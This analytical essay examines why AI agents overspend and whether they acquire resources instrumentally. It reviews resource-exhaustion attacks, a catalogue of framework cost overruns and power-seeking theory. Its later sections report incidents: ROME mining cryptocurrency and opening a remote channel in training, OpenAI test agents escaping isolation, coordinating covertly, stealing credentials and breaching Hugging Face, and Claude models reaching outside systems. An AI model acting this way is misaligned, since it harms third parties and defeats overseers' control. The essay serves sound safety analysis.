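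None of these factors accounts for the resources an attacker needs. Crosby and Wallach's attack on an intrusion detector was alarming because it needed so little data. To judge which attacks on agents are worth worrying about, a reader would need to know the resources each one requires and the victim's extra cost in dollars.

### How much this applies to agents in use today

The experiments show that these attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how much damage the attacks would do in practice. Zhou and colleagues used an emulated agent with one tool and prewritten results. Dong and colleagues tested a similar attack on agents that could run commands, and the most any of them wrote was 5,333 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues' agents averaged more than 57,000. The models and the strength of the attacks also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that an agent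 with only one tool may be unable to avoid tedious work that a real agent would automate.

A realistic setting can also make these attacks more damaging. Lee and colleagues measured much larger factors for the coding agent than for the simpler one, and in most of their comparisons the 14 hostile tools did at least as much damage alongside ordinary tools as alone. Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled runs to protect their budget, so they didn't measure what happens when an agent triggers a malicious skill every half hour overnight.

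The age of the models is another problem. Zhang and colleagues relied on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Lee and colleagues tested only models with public weights, partly because attacking a commercial service could break its terms of use. Newer models may be better at noticing that they aren't making progress. But Yu and colleagues used models from 2026 and still found large increases in resource use, including the 94-fold increase with Sonnet 5. They simulated the background job and reported only selected tasks, so their results don't show how often a real customer could cause such increases.

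There is better evidence that the weaknesses are common. AgentDoS, a tool that Luo, Dai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, searches for them by fuzzing. It automatically generates many inputs and steers them towards suspicious parts of a program. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found 36 vulnerabilities that could exhaust resources across 16 of 20 open-source agents. This count doesn't show how expensive each vulnerability is to its victim, or whether anyone has exploited it outside a laboratory.

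## Why do agents overspend when nobody attacks them?

An agent can overspend without being attacked when a tool fails, a setting gets lost, or two agents keep asking each other questions. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 open-source agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents.

### How Khan found the cases

Khan, an independent researcher, studied bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. Khan chose popular frameworks that either offered some kind of spending limit or had a bug report about runaway costs, then searched their bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A report qualified if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific fault, or included an admission of the problem by the framework's maintainers.

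This produced 110 entries dating from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed overruns, in which a user described actual overspending. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken. Fourteen were requests for a limit, and five were hard to classify.

The largest reported loss, about $2,150, dominates the catalogue's dollar total. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in compaction, the summarising of old history. At least ten other reports described the same fault. A chief executive described a similar sum in Fortune (2026), saying his own agent ran up about $1,000 in a weekend.

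### What went wrong

Khan sorted all 110 entries, including those that weren't confirmed overruns, into eight mechanisms. The main ones work like this:

- **Retry loops (27 entries).** A step fails and the software tries it again, paying each time. One attempt may cost only a few cents, but nothing limits the total.
- **Poor cost visibility (22).** The operator can't see what the agent is spending. Users of one framework, Pydantic AI, reported that providers' usage figures left some usage out, which makes any running total too low.
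- **Growing context (13).** The text sent to the model keeps getting longer. In a framework called Mastra, a component that only observes the agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.
- **Missing budgets (12).** The framework has no dependable limit on total spending. Some users of LangGraph and CrewAI relied on a cap on the number of steps instead, although one step can cost far more than another.
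- **Delegation (11).** Several agents share a budget and check it at the same moment. Each finds enough money left, and together they spend more than there is.
- **Images (6).** A framework writes an image out as a long string of characters and sends it to the model as text. One image caused what Khan calls a 31x context overflow.

The other entries involve growing stores of data (13) and frameworks that silently drop a developer's settings before they reach the provider (6).

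Some of these faults are easy to fix, and maintainers fixed several within a day or two of the first report. Others involve a trade-off. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, said the team had decided not to shorten the agent's history because doing so "would introduce silent errors". A shorter history would make the agent cost less, but the agent might lose something it needed without anybody noticing.

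### How reliable the sorting is

A second rater, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, sorted the entries independently. Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed in 101 of 113 ratings (89.4%) on a set of four basic labels. The published figures imply that chance would have produced about 35% agreement, so kappa is high, at κ = (0.894 − 0.350) / (1 − 0.350) = 0.837.

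However, those four labels were "bug, fixed", "bug, not fixed", "comment by a maintainer" and "feature request". Khan separately divided the entries into 63 confirmed overruns and 47 others, and the labels don't determine that division. In one place the paper gives 0.837 as the agreement on that division, but its detailed account makes clear that the second rater scored the four labels instead. The figure therefore shows that two people can usually tell a bug report from a feature request, but not that they would both count 63 confirmed overruns.

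The two raters' agreement on the eight mechanisms was only 0.44. If both used the categories about as often as Khan did, they chose the same mechanism for roughly half the entries. They agreed well on poor cost visibility (0.78) and fairly well on images (0.65), but the other categories overlap. For example, a tool might return too much text, which makes the next step fail and starts a retry loop in a framework with no budget. That case could reasonably go under three headings. Khan calls the eight categories exploratory, and the claim that about a quarter of the entries are retry loops is best read as a rough guess.

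### Why the catalogue can't show how common overruns are

Khan chose frameworks that showed signs of budget trouble, so finding many cases in them reveals little about agents in general. The catalogue also can't show how often overruns happen, because nobody knows how many times people ran these 21 frameworks without a problem. It leaves out closed products such as Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and any overruns that companies did not disclose.

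To reduce the first problem, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost complaints and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. This is better evidence that overspending is widespread, but it gives the share of projects with reports, not the share of runs that overspend. One person classified all the reports and had only the title and first comment for more than half of them.

Khan found no case in which somebody prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but the selection affects this result too. Prevented overruns don't usually lead to bug reports, so a search of bug reports would be unlikely to find any.

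The dates need checking too. Khan dates the two searches that supplied nearly all the entries to the summer and autumn of 2025, but counts 15 entries from 2026. Khan may have just misdescribed the method, but the mismatch makes the search harder to repeat.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection from the security company Cyera, has similar limits. It covers 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted without authorisation. The text lists 19 of them under financial harm, but the chart shows 10. Deleted data and code form a much larger group, at 65 or 69 incidents. Runaway bills may be less common than deletions, or people may be more likely to report a deleted database than an embarrassing bill.

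A real estimate would need a sample of sessions chosen without regard to cost, such as the 4,300 that Zhu and colleagues collected. Someone would then have to judge how much of the spending in each session advanced the task.

### The accounting agent

Two widely repeated stories involve sums more than twenty times larger than any in Khan's catalogue. One is about an accounting agent at a global financial-services company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes it to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business. Pogorelec (2026) covered the same report for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details here follow Churchill, whose article also promotes his company's way of running agents.

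The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in the company's ledger. It came across a corrupted null value (a field that should have been marked as empty) and called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent kept trying to correct the value when it could have stopped or passed the record to a person. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

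These figures work out to more than four calls per second, at about $3.33 each. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, $3.33 buys more than 800,000 uncached input tokens, a huge amount of text for an agent to process four times a second. So the agent probably made many calls at once, or much of the money went to services other than the model. Churchill describes the calls only as "high-cost API calls".

By the definitions used so far, this was runaway consumption. The company had given the agent its access to the databases, and nothing in Churchill's account suggests that it obtained more. But the case shows that an agent can do serious harm besides running up a bill, using only the access it was given.

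### Where the $47,000 loop came from

In the other story, four agents researched market data. One asked another for help, the second asked for clarification, and they went on like this for 11 days while the bill reached $47,000.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company describing its own team's experience. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium blog post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's newsletter *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published it.

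But GetOnStack's account also advertises its product, a platform with built-in spending limits for agents, and the retellings add no independent evidence, such as an invoice. The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained.

The growth in costs is also odd for a single conversation between two agents. Costs rose sevenfold from the first week to the second, sevenfold again in the third and threefold in the fourth. A single conversation's costs shouldn't keep rising like that for weeks, because its calls stop getting more expensive once the history reaches the model's maximum input length. Perhaps more conversations got stuck over time, or more people were using the system. According to RapidFlow Automation, the team assumed that the number of users was growing.

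The story has also changed in the retelling. In Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, which appears to be a repost of the original, the team "watched the bill climb". In Anhaia's version, nobody noticed until the monthly invoice arrived. Anhaia also notes that the agents' separate jobs (research, analysis, verification and summary) appear in the Tech Startups article but not in the one on Medium.

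Two agents in Shapira and colleagues' study talked to each other for nine days, so a loop of this kind is possible, though theirs was cheap. The $47,000 figure is unverified and comes from a company with something to sell, so it isn't a reliable guide to what a typical loop costs.

### Missing limits or persistent models?

The usual explanation is that nobody told the agent when to stop. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, gives this explanation for the $47,000 loop and for an earlier one in Claude Code that reportedly cost $16,000 to $50,000 in five hours. Churchill says much the same about the accounting agent and argues for a spending limit that the software checks before every paid action.

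This explanation has much in its favor. A hard cap on spending would have limited the damage in each of these cases, whatever caused it. It would also have helped where there was no loop. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes how an agent scanning a hobbyists' network rented oversized servers and ran up a $6,531 bill in a day. Many of Khan's mechanisms, such as dropped settings and missing usage figures, are ordinary software faults that would cost money even if the model made sensible decisions.

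But a missing limit doesn't explain why an agent keeps going, since most agents stop without reaching one. Ash, an agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, stopped by itself once its files were no longer changing. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the cost of working on the same problem varied between runs even with the same model and software, so the model's choices must account for at least part of the difference.

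One possible cause is what *Just Do It!?* (2025) calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or reliable. The study tested nine models as computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It found consistently high rates of the behaviour across 90 tasks covering three patterns of it. Smaller models looked safer, but only because they were less able to carry out the tasks.

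In the study, the models failed in several ways. Some concentrated on how to carry out a request and didn't consider whether they should. Some acted against their own reasoning, and some treated the user's request as reason enough to go ahead. Instructions to consider the context or reflect before acting helped only a little. If that carries over to spending, an operator can't fix the problem just by telling an agent to be sensible about money. But the study was about whether agents pursued goals they should have questioned, not how much they spent doing so.

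Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to runaway consumption in *BioBlue*. They gave language models simple text simulations lasting 100 steps, in which the models had to keep a quantity near a target, balance several goals, or harvest a resource without exhausting it. Some of the simulations worked like thirst, where the right response is to drink enough and then stop. The models often began well, and some runs went well to the end. In others, the models later started pushing one quantity as high as possible and neglecting the rest, and they rarely recovered.

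This is suggestive because the models had behaved correctly earlier in the same run, so they seem to have understood the task. But the simulations were very different from a real agent running up a bill. They were also repetitive, and a model that repeatedly sees its own recent actions may simply continue the pattern, which would look like a drive to maximise something even if the model had none.

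Agents may overspend because training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so taught them to persist, which is especially plausible if training didn't penalize extra steps. These studies can't show whether that happened, because they tested finished models and didn't compare training methods. Some of the overspending may not be persistence if, as Bai and colleagues suggest, models often can't tell that they are stuck. Ash's overspending is harder to explain that way, because Ash left its background scripts running even after predicting the waste.

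A missing limit explains why a bill reached $50,000 instead of $50, while the model's behaviour helps explain why some agents started looping. Both contributed to the accounting agent's overspending. It would have cost almost nothing if the model had given up after the tool failed, or if its spending had been capped at $50.

The difference matters when treating overspending as a warning. A large bill caused by a missing limit is evidence about the operator. Only persistence belongs to the model and could plausibly appear elsewhere, for example in an agent that works around a restriction because it won't give up on its task. In Khan's catalogue, retry loops are the most likely place to find persistence, but even there the repetition often comes from the surrounding software.

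## When would taking resources count as instrumental, and why is it predicted?

An agent takes resources instrumentally if it takes them as a means to something else. People file tax returns for the same kind of reason. Few feel any drive to fill in the forms, but not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, as Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

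Long before anyone ran a language model in a loop, theorists predicted that AI systems would gather resources because resources would help them reach their goals. They call the idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

### The argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless counteracted. Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, as Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), although its goal mentions neither.

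Bostrom put the idea in more general terms. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are one example, and self-preservation is another. Spelled out for resources, the argument needs four premises:

- More resources would help with most goals.
- Getting them is worth the cost and the risk.
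- The agent pursues a goal and can see that resources would help.
- Nothing in its training or surroundings counteracts the tendency.

### Would more resources help?

Bostrom expects AI agents to seek resources because he thinks a capable enough agent could put basic resources to almost any use. Extra computers would let it think faster or for longer, and extra materials would let it build backups and defences. Few critics deny that resources are often useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list are useful, but warns that this claim can become true by definition. If "power" means being able to get what you want at no cost, it is useful in the same trivial sense as free birthday candles.

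In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the claim a mathematical basis. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states where the agent's action in each state determines the next one, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

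An informal companion to the paper *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a simple example. An agent can take some candy and stay with it forever, or it can wait. If it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug, and it stays with that choice forever. When only the long run matters, the agent should end up wherever the reward is highest. If we assign the rewards at random, each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, and two require waiting. So waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

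Turner and colleagues measure how much a state s lets an agent achieve by

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which it can't change. The average runs over many reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n has an expected value of n/(n + 1). The candy state, with one possible future, therefore has a POWER of 1/2, while the waiting state, with two, has 2/3.

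The proof doesn't depend on random rewards. If a reward function makes candy the best ending, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes waiting optimal. Each reward function that favours candy can be paired this way with one that favours waiting, so among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour waiting as favour candy. Turner and colleagues prove this for any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger contains a copy of the smaller, provided the sets don't overlap with each other's alternatives in certain ways. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

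These results apply only to worlds with finitely many states, agents that see everything relevant, and policies that are exactly optimal. The result about long-run outcomes also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over time. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

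They also didn't prove that agents gather resources. In the paper, they only conjectured it for agents that care almost as much about the future as the present. Gathering resources isn't the same as keeping options open, since renting a second machine uses up money that could have bought something else. Keeping options open isn't always optimal either. The companion piece describes a small world in which, for one way of distributing rewards, the move that leaves the agent with fewer options has about a 91% chance of being optimal.

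Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but an agent fixing tests on a $5 budget has little chance of that.

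### Would it be worth the cost?

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro summarizes the argument by saying that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more. Gallow objects that resources can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

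One reply is that a superintelligent agent would find resources easy to acquire. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. I don't think this settles the matter, since greater ability can reduce the time and effort an action takes whatever the agent wants. Bostrom also claims less than the objection suggests. He accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire or use resources may not find them worth the effort, and that competition from equally powerful agents complicates the prediction.

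Gallow also tests the thesis formally by imagining an agent whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, such as calculating more digits of pi or stopping to seize some computers, the agent's desires are as likely to favour one as the other, because every set of desires that favours the computers has a mirror image that favours the digits.

When an agent with random desires has more options or makes several decisions in a row, it tends to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or allow more choices later. The last tendency resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow argues that it isn't a tendency to stay alive or gain resources. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette allows more choices later, so the agent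 may well prefer it.

This test is weak because it assumes random desires, while people give agents tasks, many of which go better with more computing power. Gallow acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it want to do that task, but sets the point aside. Some tasks, such as fetching milk, give an agent little reason to acquire resources. Whether an agent has such a reason therefore depends more on its task than on the range of all possible goals.

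This also limits how much the most recent criticism matters here. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence. Explaining why an agent would rent one machine without permission requires a much weaker version of the thesis. Under that version, the agent has a reason to rent the machine, but we can't infer how often agents will act on such a reason.

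### Does the agent pursue a goal?

Turner has sharply criticised applying the theorems to real AI systems. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe agents that maximise a reward function. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that reward in modern training controls how strongly each example changes the model, and that the finished model needn't be trying to get reward.

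A second problem with counting reward functions is that training doesn't choose at random among everything that fits the training data. Turner borrows an example in which a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. Almost all the functions that fit those sums give wrong answers to other sums, but trained networks learn to add. Even if most possible agents would seek power, that doesn't show that training will produce one that does.

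A follow-up paper by Turner, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. It requires only that a decision process be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require power, more of the settings lead to power-seeking. This answers the complaint about perfect optimality, but the argument still relies on counting settings, and in a 2024 essay Turner dismissed both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

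Before looking for flaws in the basic case for existential risk from AI, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists several other reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, so people will probably build them, and training may produce them by accident. Turner's essay leaves out systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous, and Turner worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

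This reply is somewhat persuasive for the agents discussed here, since each has a task and a loop that keeps it working. But an agent can follow a task without consistently choosing whatever serves that task best. An agent that can't tell it is stuck may also fail to notice that a second machine would help.

### Does anything counteract the tendency?

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro was pessimistic about restrictions on self-improvement. He said an intelligent system would treat any barrier to a useful change as a problem to solve. The same reasoning would apply to a spending limit.

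The prediction applies only if respecting the limit on resources isn't part of the agent's goal. If the goal is to fix the tests using only what its operator gave it, an agent that takes someone else's password has failed. Omohundro, whose definition of a drive allows for this, recommends building systems with cooperative goals. But it is difficult to train a model that reliably has the restricted goal and not just the goal of passing the tests, and no theorem about optimal policies shows how often training succeeds.

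### A definition in three conditions

An agent acquires resources instrumentally when all of these are true:

- **Growth:** its stock of resources, or its access to them, grows beyond its grant.
- **Purpose:** the growth serves a further goal that the agent is pursuing.
- **Dependence:** the agent would have acted otherwise if the growth hadn't served that goal.

The growth condition excludes an agent that merely wastes what it has, and the purpose condition excludes a faulty script that starts twenty unauthorised servers for no reason. The dependence condition is needed because an agent can take a useful resource for some reason other than its usefulness. For example, a model might always rent the largest machine because the examples in its training did so. The machine would help with a big job, but the model would have rented it for a small one too, so it is acting out of habit rather than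 using the machine as a means to an end.

Asking for more budget doesn't increase what an agent has. If the operator agrees, the grant grows too, so the agent still holds nothing beyond it. The agent may well be asking for instrumental reasons, but it has left the decision to the operator. A request based on a lie is harder to classify. An operator who approves $500 because the agent invented a deadline hasn't really agreed to the spending, so it seems best not to count money obtained this way as part of the grant.

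An agent that rents a larger machine with permission gains computing power, probably because its task needs it, but stays within what it was allowed to do. This is less clear if the operator said "use whatever you need" and the agent chose a machine that costs a hundred times more than expected, because nobody specified the limits of that permission.

**An agent keeps or takes resources after finishing its task.** If it only leaves its rented machines running, it is wasting resources it was given. If it goes on to take machines it had no permission to use, it is gaining resources, but their purpose isn't obvious because the task is over. The agent may be repeating a habit, in which case the acquisition isn't instrumental. Or it may have a goal beyond the task, or may be treating the task as unfinished. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it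 could continue acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32.

Hoarding is the most worrying of these cases and the hardest to classify. Applying the dependence condition requires knowing what the agent would have done in a different situation, and a log records only what it did.

### A task that improves with retries

Even an ordinary task can give an agent a reason to want more resources. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. One more attempt raises that chance by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. The last column assumes that success is worth $10.

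| Attempts in the budget | Chance of success | Added by one more attempt | Value of that attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 percentage points | 35 cents |
| 16 | 81% | 1.9 percentage points | 19 cents |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 percentage points | 12 cents |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.05 percentage points | half a cent |

Going from 10 attempts to 20 raises the chance of success by about 23 percentage points, while the next 30 attempts add fewer than 12. An agent always has some reason to want a larger budget, but that reason soon becomes very weak.

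If the agent's objective includes cost, a tiny reason to try again may not justify another attempt. Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents, paid in advance. The agent should buy 16, because the seventeenth is worth only 19 cents. If its objective counts only success, every further attempt is worth having, even the thousandth. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps checking for the same reason. Bostrom adds the conditions that acquiring more has no downside that matters to the agent and that nothing else it could do would be better.

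The calculation is different for an agent that pays for each attempt and stops when it succeeds. After 50 failures, the next attempt still has a 10% chance of success. Its expected value is $1 and it costs 20 cents, so the agent should continue, however much it has already spent. This reasoning holds only if the agent is sure the task can be done.

Suppose instead that there was an even chance at the start that the task was impossible. The chance that the next attempt works falls to 2.6% after ten failures and 1.1% after twenty. At these prices, the agent should give up after 14 failures. An agent whose objective includes the cost can therefore still run up a large bill if it is too confident that the task is possible. If Bai and colleagues are right that models often can't recognise an unsolvable task, this overconfidence may cause some runaway retries.

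An agent whose objective counts only its operator's bill has a reason to stop after 14 failures on the operator's account, but not on a stranger's machine, where more attempts add nothing to that bill. Penalising spending could therefore make unauthorised acquisition more attractive, unless the agent also counts harm to other people or treats their machines as off limits.

The retry example offers some theoretical support for treating runaway consumption as a warning. An agent that ignores how much it consumes would use up its whole grant on ever less useful attempts and would also have a reason to take more, so the same flaw could cause both. But Omohundro expected rational systems to use resources efficiently as well as acquire them, moving them to wherever they are most useful. An agent that opens the same file fifty times is failing to do that. Its waste may show that it ignores how much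 it consumes, or that it plans too badly to acquire much.

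## Have AI agents taken resources nobody gave them?

Yes, in 2025 and 2026 developers reported agents that took passwords, access to other companies' servers, and computing power meant for something else. Most of these agents were trying to finish a difficult task, and there is little evidence that any wanted resources for a purpose of their own. Cases of agents seeking money are rarer, and the best known involves an agent called ROME.

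### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an open-source agent model based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers describe the case in *Let It Flow* (2025). They trained ROME on Alibaba's cloud servers using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME made its attempts inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems.

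Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers being used to train ROME, an AI model. The violations included probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing long calculations. The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. They could see in the logs that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic.

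ROME used some of the team's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to mine cryptocurrency. This took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. ROME also opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require either.

The developers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using reinforcement learning on an agent with tools. "Instrumental" implies that ROME mined because the coins would help it do something else, while "side effect" implies that training produced the mining by accident and it served no purpose. Their account of the incident doesn't settle which is right. The developers don't say how many episodes there were or who would have received the coins, and they don't provide a full record of any episode. They say they analysed their logs statistically, but they report only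 three broad categories of safety problem, without counts.

At least four explanations fit what they published:

- **ROME was raising money for a goal.** The coins would have to go to an account that the agent could use later. Since a training episode ends and its sandbox closes, it is hard to see how ROME would have spent them.
- **ROME was repeating something it had learned.** Its training data included code from about a million public repositories and command-line sessions from developer forums. Some of that material probably shows people setting up mining software.
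- **Training reinforced the mining by accident.** Each attempt received one overall score. If ROME happened to mine during an attempt that passed its tests, training could have made mining more likely even though it contributed nothing. The developers' method tries to assign credit to shorter stretches of an attempt, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.
- **Somebody else's code did the mining.** ROME worked on software taken from public repositories, which sometimes contain malicious packages. If it installed one, the logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the mining, but the coins would go to the package's author.

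The last explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because secret mining and hidden remote access are typical of ordinary malware when they occur together. The developers knew about the danger, since they later planted malicious files in practice tasks to make ROME safer. They don't say whether they looked for such files in the original episodes. However, they had the full logs, and they describe the agent as "proactively" starting the tool calls, which suggests they saw more than a routine installation.

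The mining may not even count as resource acquisition. The developers describe the GPUs as "provisioned", meaning set aside for use, but don't say whether ROME was allowed to use them for its tasks. If it was, it misused resources it already had. The remote-access channel is a clearer case, because it gave somebody or something a connection that the sandbox was meant to prevent. Knowing the commands ROME ran and the address of the account collecting the coins would resolve most of these doubts.

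### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In a much better documented case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

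OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The agents were mostly running on an unreleased research model. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to get online and to leave one another messages on an internal service. Over the following days they took:

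- 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed on the internet;
- control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers, along with some private data and the passwords to other systems;
- administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters;
- one another's computing power, because agents with separate tasks pooled their work.

Each agent had its own share of computing power, so an agent that got others to work on its problem had more than its operator meant to give it, even though OpenAI's total stayed the same.

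Unlike ROME's mining, most of this had an obvious purpose, because the agents were looking for answers to their test questions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, compared with about 22% if every task had been equally likely to come up. So the agents seem to have sought extra access mainly when they were stuck, as one would expect if they took it as a means to an end. This evidence isn't conclusive, because agents with unsolvable tasks also kept working longer and so had more time to find the messages.

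OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Of the 2026 disclosures, this comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the agents were gathering things with many possible uses before they had a specific need for them. But they had started with an assigned task and picked up much of the behaviour from one another's messages. For example, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO".

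Other agents that read the same messages refused to take part. One concluded that the activity was "clearly unethical", and some took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Whatever inclination the agents had, it wasn't always strong enough to make them take part.

The agents also wasted a lot of effort. Most of those discussing the tasks already had the answer they had to submit, but they had read a public version of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the right answer, which didn't improve their scores.

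OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the later security response didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents produced so much traffic that the internal service went down. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, then restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and this alert finally exposed the agents. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

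OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be a generous estimate, because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

The stolen access also remained usable after the agents that took it were gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test on 19 July, a different unreleased model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator rights. The first public account was also incomplete. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* cites a report that independent investigators found the agents had communicated through more than ten websites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

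### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

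Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. Four in 481 million would be a misleadingly low rate, because in most of the unflagged transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system.

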